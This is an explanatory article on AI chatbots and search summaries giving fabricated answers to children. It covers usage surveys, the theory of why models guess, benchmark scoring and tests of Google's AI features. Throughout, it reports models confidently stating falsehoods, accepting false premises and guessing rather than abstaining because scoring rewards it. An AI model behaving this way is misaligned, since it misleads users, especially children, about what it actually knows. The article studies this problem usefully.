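# Fabricated answers from AI systems in children's education, and how children can be taught to evaluate sources

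## Fabricated answers and how children meet them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to write fluent replies to questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and search engines now place model-written summaries above their lists of links. Much of what these systems write is accurate, but some of it is false, and the false parts usually read just like the true ones. Children use these systems for homework and everyday questions, and parents and teachers wonder how a child can tell when an answer is false.

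A fabrication, which most researchers call a hallucination, is a plausible false statement that a model produces without a basis for it. For example, a pupil might ask for a book about otters and get the title, author and year of a book that doesn't exist. The model made up the title by following the patterns of similar titles, rather than copying the mistake from a document.

Other faults can look the same to the child but have different causes. An answer may be out of date because a model's training text stops at some point, so a chatbot may name a prime minister who has since left office. A model may also misread a correct web page and swap two figures or drop a "not" in its summary. Or an answer may be true but vague ("people built castles long ago for protection"), so that it needs no correction but teaches the pupil little. A child can catch the outdated answer by finding a newer page,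 and the misreading by opening the original. The otter book has no original to open, so the child has to treat the lack of search results as evidence, which is harder than comparing two dates.

### How a model writes, and what the child sees

A model writes an answer one word or word fragment at a time. It takes the question and the text so far, gives a probability to every word or fragment that could come next, picks one (usually a likely one), adds it to the text and repeats. After "The capital of Australia is", nearly all the probability falls on "Canberra", because the training text gives that answer consistently. After "The village school opened in", if hardly anyone has written about the village, dozens of years may be about equally probable. The model still picks one and states it as plainly as it stated "Canberra". Only training a model to answer "I don't know" prevents this, and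 the usual ways of scoring models have tended to reward guessing. Newer models often write out long working before they answer and can catch mistakes as they do, but they produce the working by the same procedure.

*Helping kids question what AI tells them*, a tip sheet for parents from the Washington think tank Brookings, states that "AI doesn't evaluate what is true or false." This is a fair warning for a ten-year-old but somewhat too strong as a description. When asked whether a statement is true, a current model will often answer correctly, and it may be able to check by running a search or a calculation. But the basic procedure for generating answers doesn't require each statement to pass such a check before it reaches the reader.

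A chatbot that does not look anything up answers only from what its model learned in training. It shows no sources unless someone asks for them, and then it may fabricate those too. With retrieval, the system first fetches web pages or documents, and the model writes its answer from them, usually with links. This bases the answer on sources, but it can also introduce new errors, since the system may fetch a poor page or the model may misread a good one. Many chatbots search for some questions and not for others, so a child may not know which kind of answer they are reading.

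An AI summary above search results is retrieval that the child never asked for. Researchers for Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment from an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, separate three Google products that are easy to confuse:

- AI Overview puts a summary at the top of the ordinary results page automatically.
- AI Mode is a chat window inside Search. Users click to enter it, though attaching a photo or file opens it as well, and since May 2026 a question box under every Overview has led there too.
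- Gemini is a separate chatbot.

Parents and schools can switch Gemini off, but they cannot switch off the other two without giving up Google Search. However, unlike a chatbot working alone, the search page still has ordinary links further down, so a child who distrusts the summary can check other sources immediately.

### How many children use these tools

Among recent American surveys, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers the widest age range, 9 to 17. It is a sample survey, although the organisation calls it a census. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) states that the polling firm reached the children online through parents on its own panel. More children reported having used AI search summaries (75%) than any other form of AI, including chatbots (67%). Among 9- to 12-year-olds, 67% had used the summaries.

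These figures are percentages of AI users according to the note on the chart, but of all children according to the text. The text is probably right, because 823 of the 1,204 children had used a chatbot, and that is 68%, close to the published 67%.

Estimates of how many children use AI depend heavily on what counts as AI. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026) reports that 97% of British children aged 8 to 17 had used AI in some form. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 56% of the same age group use it. The Safer Internet Centre counted voice assistants such as Alexa, which 69% of its respondents use every week, and that probably explains much of the gap. Children may also not know what to report. A ten-year-old girl told the Centre's researchers, "I'm not sure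 if I use AI or not," and it is easy to scroll past an AI search summary without reading its label.

Most pupils have used AI for schoolwork at some time, but far fewer use it regularly. Tomescu (2025), in *Teaching the AI-native generation*, reported that 80% of British pupils aged 13 to 18 use AI in their schoolwork, based on a survey for Oxford University Press. In the publisher's follow-up, *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* (Oxford University Press, 2026), only 24% regularly seek out AI tools for homework. The follow-up also included a short writing exercise, and 72% of the pupils who could have used an AI tool for it chose not to.

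Two further surveys describe what American teenagers use AI for. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), conducted for the Pew Research Center, covers chatbots, and Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) covers only schoolwork.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, census | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | 86% use AI, 24% daily; 75% have used search summaries, 67% chatbots |
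| Common Sense Media, schoolwork | 1,017 US teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2026 | 70% use AI for schoolwork |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | 64% use chatbots; 57% have searched for information with them, 54% have had help with schoolwork |
| Ofcom | UK children aged 8–17, published May 2026 | 56% use AI; 66% of those aged 16–17 |
| UK Safer Internet Centre | 2,018 UK children aged 8–17, November 2025 | 97% have used AI, voice assistants included |
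| Tomescu | 2,000 UK pupils aged 13–18, published October 2025 | 80% use AI in schoolwork |
| Oxford University Press | Almost 4,000 UK pupils aged 13–18, published June 2026 | 24% regularly seek out AI for homework |

How pupils use an answer matters more here than how many ask for one. Among American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, Common Sense Media found that 25% sometimes use an answer as it is, 35% correct or improve it using what they know, and 43% finish the work themselves and then ask AI whether they got it right. Checking work this way is often careful, but it makes the model the authority on what is correct, so a fabricated answer could lead pupils to abandon a correct one.

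### What children say about judging the answers

In the 2025 Oxford survey, Tomescu reported that 47% of pupils felt confident identifying accurate AI-generated information, 32% said they could not tell whether AI content is true, and 21% were unsure. The survey recorded how pupils rated themselves and did not ask them to judge real answers. A pupil who says they cannot tell may be more careful than one who feels sure.

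Ofcom showed teenagers an AI-generated image, and a quarter of those who had said they were confident at recognising AI content failed to identify it. Among those aged 13 to 15, 56% were confident, compared with 47% of those aged 16 and 17 (Our Safer Schools, 2026). But recognising an AI-generated image is a different skill from judging whether a chatbot's reply is true, because a pupil reading the reply already knows that AI wrote it.

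In the UK Safer Internet Centre's sample, 54% said they often check whether what AI tells them is correct. Rojas (2026), in *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents*, reports a higher figure from Google's own survey of more than 6,000 British teenagers, 77% of whom said they usually pause to ask themselves if something they have found online is trustworthy. But that question covers everything online, and pausing to think takes less effort than looking something up.

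Interviews give a different picture. For Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* (2026), researchers visited 17 children at home between November 2025 and January 2026 and asked how they judged whether information from AI was trustworthy. Most accepted the responses without checking sources. Angus, 13, trusted Google's summaries because he thought a "multibillion-dollar company" would not risk its name on them. Caleb, 9, had heard from a teacher that AI makes mistakes, and described them as mistakes "with spellings and stuff". The sample is too small to estimate a national percentage, but the interviews deserve more weight on this question than their size suggests because, unlike in a tick-box survey, an interviewer can ask children what their checking consists of. The children also generally accepted ordinary search results without checking sources, so chatbots did not create the habit.

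Children's knowledge of the technology is also patchy. In the American census, 35% of children correctly rejected the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones, and only 10% were definite about it. The statement oversimplifies the technology, for the reasons given above, and a child who answered "probably true" may have been thinking of the times AI's answers were right. Still, most children either believed the statement or did not know.

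It is hard to say how many children have been taught to judge whether information from AI is accurate. Common Sense Media found in March 2026 that 51% of children had heard from their school or a teacher how to do this, but its schoolwork survey only weeks later found 26%. The later survey excluded children under 13 and asked respondents to tick, from a list, everything a teacher had ever discussed in class. People tend to say yes less often to items on such a list than to separate questions, and an assembly or a handout might count only under the March wording. The true share could be anywhere between the two figures.

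### Judging a claim that has no author

Source evaluation means judging whether to believe a claim by considering who makes it, what evidence supports it, and what other sources say. A web page may list an author whom the reader can look up, a date that shows whether the information could be out of date, and a publisher with a reputation and perhaps something to sell. These cues can mislead, and many readers ignore them, but a teacher can point them out.

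A chatbot answer without links gives a child no author, publisher or publication date to check. The company's name appears where a publisher's would, but nobody at the company wrote or read the answer. The date of the conversation doesn't show how old the facts are. The style doesn't help either, because the prose is equally competent whether thousands of documents support a statement or none do. The child can only assess the claim itself, by comparing it with what they already know or with other sources.

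Links give the child a page with an author and a date, but the model still wrote the sentence on the screen, and a reputable link beside it does not show that the page supports it. Someone has to open the page and check. The Brookings sheet advises parents to be sceptical when a chatbot cannot provide a real source that they can find, and to have children confirm information in at least three other reliable sources before using it. This is sound advice against fabrication, because three independent sources are unlikely to contain the same invention, but following it takes a lot of work. Arjun, 14, told Ofcom's researchers that he likes AI because it does the searching for him, and checking three sources would mean searching for himself again. Few children will do that for every question, so part of the skill is knowing which answers are worth checking.

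### Why children may be at greater risk than adults

One of two recurring explanations for why fabricated answers might mislead children more than adults is that children have less prior knowledge. An adult who reads that a Roman emperor used a telescope can spot the error from what else they know about Rome. A child who is asking because the subject is new to them knows much less that would contradict the claim. Dan Williams, an assistant headteacher quoted by TechRound, said of pupils who copy from AI, "They don't yet have the knowledge to test whether something is correct."

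The other concerns how well learners monitor their own understanding, meaning whether they notice when a passage doesn't make sense to them or contradicts something they have just read. If children do this less reliably than adults, a smooth answer could make them think they have understood it when they have not. Recent school results give some indirect cause for worry. OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026) reports declining reading skills in its latest international tests of 15-year-olds, particularly in telling fact from opinion and in evaluating information. Higher performers also tended not to use AI, but this is a correlation, and weaker pupils may turn to AI because they struggle.

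Both explanations are hypotheses. Surveys of children's confidence cannot confirm them, and adults accept fabricated answers too. Testing them requires experiments in which researchers know which statements are false and record who notices. The two explanations predict different results. If the main problem is missing knowledge, a child who knows a great deal about sharks should catch a false claim about them about as often as an equally well-informed adult. If the main problem is weak monitoring, that child will sometimes miss the false claim despite knowing enough to catch it.

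## Why language models guess instead of saying they do not know

The most developed account of which questions tend to produce fabricated answers, and why models answer them at all, is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four researchers who wrote it were at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web.

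Three chatbots asked about Kalai's dissertation all got the title and year wrong. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. Kalai wrote *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Only ChatGPT got the university right, but all three titles would look plausible to anyone who knew roughly what Kalai works on. When asked for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the researchers had told it to answer only if it knew.

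Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In post-training, the developer adjusts this base model to follow instructions and make fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to fabrications even if every sentence in the collection were true, and that fabrications persist after post-training because the tests developers use to compare their models reward guessing.

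### Why writing true statements is harder than recognising them

A model that writes only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, since it would give the false ones little or no probability. The reverse is also useful: if a model is bad at the sorting, it must be bad at the writing. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem with an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements are true ones drawn from the training text, and half are false ones picked at random from all the plausible false statements. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. The theorem links its mistakes in this test to the errors it makes when it writes:

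err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong.
- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, so |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- δ (delta) measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Take every text to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off, which is 1/|E|. δ is the difference between how often the model writes texts from that group and how often they occur in the training distribution.

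The formula can be applied, for example, to 1,000 people whose birthdays appear nowhere in the training text. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. With no information about which is true, the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 possible statements. Each statement gets 1 in 365,000, just under the cut-off of 1 in 364,000, so the model rejects them all. It is wrong about all the true statements and none of the false ones, which makes err_iiv one half. No statement passes the cut-off, so δ is zero, and |V| / |E| is 1/364. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model actually writes a false birthday 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

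Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that recur throughout the text, so a good model makes almost no mistakes in the test, and the formula no longer implies that it must make spelling mistakes when it writes.

The proof deals separately with the two ways of failing the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it has given that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, those statements fall below the cut-off, where a calibrated model has to put about as much probability as the training distribution does. True statements below the cut-off can have a combined probability of at most |V| / |E|, which is small, so the rest has to go to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

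The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the model is calibrated. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration because, whenever the model gives a group of texts too much total probability, lowering the probability of the whole group improves its predictions. OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after later training. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards.

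### Facts that appear only once

Capital cities, like birthdays, follow no pattern, but the training text repeats them so often that models rarely get them wrong. Models are more likely to get an arbitrary fact wrong when the text mentions it once or not at all.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model is missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should fabricate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The model may well remember a birthday it saw once, but these one-off facts matter mainly because they indicate how many other people's birthdays never appeared.

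The full theorem subtracts three corrections from this share, for miscalibration, the number of possible wrong answers, and the amount of training data. The last correction is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. The estimate is close to the best possible, because the researchers describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely higher than the share of one-offs.

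Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this part of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, for models that write without being asked a question and cannot abstain. Their example was a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that composes whole sentences of this sort will nearly always write something false.

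Kalai and Vempala also concluded that their theorem gives no reason why a model must fabricate references. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear repeatedly, on personal web pages, in catalogues and in other people's bibliographies, and few appear only once. The dissertation example does not fit this conclusion very well, because the title of Kalai's dissertation is probably on several web pages too. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the later paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest another cause, which is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That seems plausible, but it is much less precise than the theorem, and it has to explain made-up references, the kind of fabrication that a pupil with a reading list is most likely to meet.

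### Why a guess scores better than abstention

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. But most benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% confident would earn 0.6 points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Even a blind guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still rank below a fair answer with factual errors.

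"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, which the 2026 version corrects to 3.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it scores better by saying "I don't know".

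| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 |

Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have taken off marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that testers should state the rule in the question they give the model, as exams do for candidates. Testers can then vary the confidence threshold and check whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty for mistakes rises.

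OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the first paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. This benchmark is a set of short factual questions on which each reply counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*).

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

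The older o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy alone, with 24 correct answers to GPT-5-thinking-mini's 22. But o4-mini answered 99 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini answered only 48, so someone reading an answer from o4-mini had a 24% chance of reading a correct one, compared with 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. The questions were deliberately hard, so neither figure is a fair estimate of how often the models would be right about homework.

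In a later rerun, Kalai and colleagues also told both models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini, which had left 63.2% of the questions unanswered in the ordinary version, now answered nearly all of them. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so it had not been declining to answer because it knew less. However, its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, which is almost ten more wrong answers for each additional right one.

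For the *Nature* paper, the researchers also tested whether accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy. They had four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A developer looking only at accuracy would reject this remedy. But when each wrong answer was penalized one point, the remedy raised all four models' average scores, with Gemini's rising from 0.43 to 0.52.

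The same experiment suggests what happens when a user asks a model to be careful. Without the double-answer check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 under the one-point penalty when the question did not mention the penalty, and 0.18 when it did. The other three models improved too. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even when told the penalty, so they would have done better by never answering. A child who adds "only answer if you are sure" to a question can probably expect somewhat fewer fabrications, but the remaining answers still need checking.

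### Which of a child's questions are riskier

Kalai and colleagues did not test children's questions, so what follows is inferred from their account. It applies to a chatbot that answers without searching.

| Question | What the training text probably contains | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| What do plants need to make food? | The same answer, thousands of times | Low |
| When did our village school open? | One mention, or none | High |
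| How many soldiers fought at the Battle of Hastings? | Many accounts of the battle, with differing estimates | Moderate for a range, higher for an exact figure |
| Which books about otters can I cite, with authors and years? | Many real titles, and many similar ones | High, although most real titles appear more than once |
| Why did Queen Victoria ban bicycles? | Nothing, because she did not | Depends on whether the model corrects the question |

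The last row is a false-premise question, which assumes something untrue. Kalai and Vempala mention a similar case, in which there may be no true way to finish a sentence about the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami".

Sums and spelling puzzles are different because there is a rule to follow, and mistakes come from how a model handles the problem. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models process text in fragments of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working first, went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

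The risk of fabrication can also change within a single answer. A paragraph on the Great Fire of London may start with the year and the bakery, which children's history books usually mention, and go on to name a particular shopkeeper and the value of his stock. A pupil who confirms the year and the bakery still has very little evidence that the details about the shopkeeper are true. Testing a chatbot on familiar facts has the same weakness, because a ten-year-old mostly knows the facts that are repeated most often in the training text. The chatbot will probably answer correctly, and the pupil may then trust it on a more obscure subject, such as the village school.

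### Objections to the account

The theorem in the 2023 paper does not show that fabrication is unavoidable, although the paper's title suggests it and many people have drawn that conclusion. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never fabricates by giving it a calculator and a list of questions and answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem concerns base models that are calibrated as predictors of text, and a developer can give up that kind of calibration in post-training. The resulting system answers fewer questions, and it is hard to say how many refusals children would tolerate before trying another chatbot.

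*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same framework, raises a more technical objection by pointing out that Kalai and Vempala's model has no notion of truth beyond what the source documents contain. If the documents are Wikipedia, any statement missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. This matters for things that a model could work out, but less for birthdays, which nobody can deduce. The 2025 paper avoids part of the problem by starting from a given division into valid texts and errors, but it still leaves out degrees of error, so a date that is one year off counts the same as an invented war.

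The argument about scoring has weaker evidence than the argument about pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that common benchmarks reward guessing and that a useful remedy scores poorly on them, but they did not train otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules and compare the results. They also put much of the responsibility on industry-wide tests, although each developer decides what to reward in its own training. OpenAI got GPT-5-thinking-mini to abstain on half of the SimpleQA questions without any change to the leaderboards. So the benchmarks probably encourage guessing, but they don't force a company to release a model that guesses.

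Retrieval is the most important practical objection, and it does weaken the first half of the account. Once the system has found a page with the opening date of the village school, the model no longer has to remember the date. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason why a model must misreport a document it has been given, because a developer can check the output against the document and filter out mistakes. In practice, such errors still occur.

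Even when a model can search for sources, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess over "I don't know" if the search finds nothing useful. Some questions have no published answer. For a child, search should help most with obscure facts that somebody has put online. If nobody has written about the village school, the search may bring up pages about other schools nearby, and an answer based on those pages would also come with links.

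### How often current models guess

The best independent figures for late 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025) designed it to penalise wrong answers but not abstentions, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0.

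The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the replies that were not correct, a group that includes abstentions and partial answers. A model that got half of the questions right and had a rate of 4% would therefore have answered 2% of all the questions wrongly, not 4%.

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46. These figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% wrongly, more than four times as many, even though it was the more knowledgeable model. Roughly nine in ten of Gemini's definite answers were correct, compared with three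 in four of Claude's. The o4-mini comparison showed the same pattern at a much lower level of knowledge.

Scores on the benchmark have risen a lot over the year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with 44. Gemini 4 Carbon later scored 54 on a harder version, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that models had mostly mastered. Scores rose partly because models know more. Artificial Analysis reported that the highest accuracy rose from 57% in April 2026 to 67% by September.

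Hallucination rates have also fallen, from a low of 17% in April to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in November, but they are a poor measure on their own. In September, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can score this low by declining almost every question it cannot answer, even if it can answer very few.

Newer models do not always abstain, or say they do not know, more often than older ones. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, a news report from spring 2026, notes that GPT-5.5 knew more than its rivals but gave wrong answers more often and abstained less often. System cards, in which developers report their own tests of a model, show similarly mixed results for Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual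 questions without sources. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. For Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

These figures are hard to translate into a rate for children. The original benchmark's 6,000 questions were expert-level, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a ten-year-old's questions are mostly much easier. But Artificial Analysis got its top scores with models at high-effort settings, and a free chatbot may run a smaller model or spend less time on each answer. The benchmark also measures what a model can recall, which matters less for the search summaries that many children read.

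## Google's AI answers tested on accounts set up for children

Common Sense Media tested AI Overview and AI Mode, the two AI features of Google Search, between 19 May and 1 July 2026, on accounts its researchers had set up as children's. Some accounts were for an 11-year-old whose parent managed the settings, and others were for a 15-year-old without parental supervision. All had SafeSearch on, a filter that mainly removes explicit material. The researchers ran more than 2,600 prompts and audited more than 2,100 of the sources the answers cited. They saw no meaningful difference between the two ages and combined the results.

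Only about a fifth of the prompts tested accuracy: 278 on history and 280 on current events, including the false-premise questions. The overall rating of "unacceptable risk" rests mainly on other tests, in which the features missed signs of mental-health crises and gave instructions for making deepfakes. Common Sense Media gave a milder rating, "high risk", for how well the product does its job, because the answers were usually right. The researchers also gave AI Mode 180 homework assignments and reported that it completed all of them, but they did not report how many of its answers were correct.

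### Accuracy by type of question

| Type of question | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer, such as who holds an office | 85–90% accurate | 90–100% accurate |
| News from the past few days | About 75% fully accurate | About 75% fully accurate |
| False premise | About 50% rejected | About 80% rejected |
| History, asked more than once | 43% materially different (both features together) | 43% materially different (both features together) |

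A news summary contains more details that could be wrong than an officeholder's name does, which may explain part of the drop from around 90% to 75%. The wrong answers usually got the general picture right but the details wrong. For example, during a disease outbreak that American health officials were investigating, both features named the right disease but gave numbers of cases, states and hospital admissions that did not match the official ones.

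In another test, the researchers asked who was first on Billboard's ranking of artists. AI Overview named Taylor Swift and added that it was her first week at the top, although she holds the record for the most weeks there. The right answer was Drake, according to Klein's (2026) *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids*. Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's AI assessments, told Klein that Swift may be over-represented in the model's data. A mix-up between two charts seems more likely, because Swift had the top song on Billboard's separate song ranking.

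The percentages in the table are rough. Common Sense Media does not break down the 280 current-events prompts, but if they were split evenly between the two features and the three types of question, each percentage would be based on about 47 answers. Some of those were repeats of the same question. With 47 answers, a measured rate of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%. The gap between 50% and 80% on false premises is probably too wide to be chance, but the gap between the two features on known-answer questions could be due to chance.

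### Questions about things that never happened

The researchers' false-premise questions covered plausible events that had not happened, outcomes nobody could know yet, made-up facts about particular organisations, and common misinformation. One question was about a Supreme Court ruling "last Thursday" on student data privacy. There was no such ruling, but AI Overview described a unanimous decision, named the defendant and summarised what the court had held. It also listed the final provisions of a child-safety bill that had not become law, and gave a $400 million settlement figure for a case against TikTok that was still in the courts.

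These failures are serious, but a 50% failure rate on such questions does not mean that AI Overview is wrong half the time. The overall error rate also depends on how many of a child's questions assume something untrue. If that share is q, and AI Overview gets 12.5% of ordinary questions wrong (the middle of the range for known-answer questions), then:

overall error rate = (1 − q) × 12.5% + q × 50%

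The overall rate is about 14% if one question in twenty has a false premise, and 20% if one in five does. Nobody seems to have measured how often children ask such questions. They could well ask them more often than adults do, since a child who half remembers a lesson may ask why Edison invented the telephone, but this is a guess.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured the same gap under more controlled conditions. In February 2026 they asked six chatbots, all with web search, multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. For four of the chatbots, they altered one factual detail in some of the questions, as a user might when misremembering a story. Those four scored 88% to 96% on the ordinary questions and 19% to 70% on the altered ones.

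Detecting a false premise and finding the right answer were also partly separate abilities. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the altered questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% but answered 70% correctly because, as Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) explains, its search often found the right facts anyway. A child may therefore get a correct answer with no warning about the mistake in the question, or a warning without the correct answer.

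A false premise can be an ordinary one. TechRound reports that when the British consumer organisation Which? mentioned a £25,000 yearly allowance in a question about tax-free savings, neither ChatGPT nor Copilot pointed out that the limit was £20,000.

Some independent evidence supports the finding that AI Overview handles false premises worse than a chat window does. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while AI summaries above search results did worse. Grabenstein (2026), in *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds*, quotes Torney's suggestion that Google may run a cheaper and faster model for AI Overview because so many people use it. Torney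 added that this was speculation.

### When the same question gets a different answer

When the researchers repeated a history question word for word, 43% of the repeats produced answers that differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective. Only a difference in accuracy necessarily involves an error. For example, when the researchers asked who created the first accurate world map, one answer concentrated on European mapmakers and another included mapmakers from elsewhere. Both answers could be defensible, because the question depends on how accurate a map has to be.

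The other history result suggests that much of the variation was of this harmless or semi-harmless sort. The researchers rated 92% of the history answers adequate or better, meaning that the answers included most of the expected points and raised no red flags. If they asked each question twice, the inadequate 8% could affect at most 16% of the pairs, so at least 27% of the pairs would consist of two adequate answers that differed. That minimum would be lower if they asked each question more than twice, and an adequate answer can still contain a wrong date.

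When the same search gives different answers, it causes trouble for teachers even if every answer is true. A teacher who tries a question before a lesson cannot know which answer the pupils will see, although Torney suggests building a lesson around the differences. A pupil who gets an answer with little detail has no reason to suspect that a classmate would get a fuller one from the same search.

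Getting the same answer again doesn't prove much either. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Repeating the question would not necessarily expose that kind of mistake.

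### How an answer with real links can misstate its sources

The links in Google's AI answers generally lead to real pages that the system consulted, but mistakes can still enter between the page and the sentence. Suppose a pupil asks when the castle near their school burned down:

1. The system searches for pages about the castle. It may find a page about another castle with the same name, or a page that was wrong to begin with. In this case it finds two good pages.
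2. The model takes in the relevant passages. One page mentions a fire that destroyed the stables in 1648. The other mentions that the castle was a ruin by 1700.
3. The model combines and shortens the passages, and may fill gaps with what it learned in training. It writes, "The castle burned down in 1648."
4. The answer appears with links to both pages.

Both links work and lead to pages about the right castle, but neither page says that it burned down. A pupil who has learned about footnotes will assume that the linked page supports the sentence beside it. Common Sense Media points out that a link in an AI answer means only that the system consulted the page and that the information might be there. Shortening also favours claims that many sources repeat, so AI answers tend to omit dissenting studies and unresolved debates, which makes the subject look more settled than it is.

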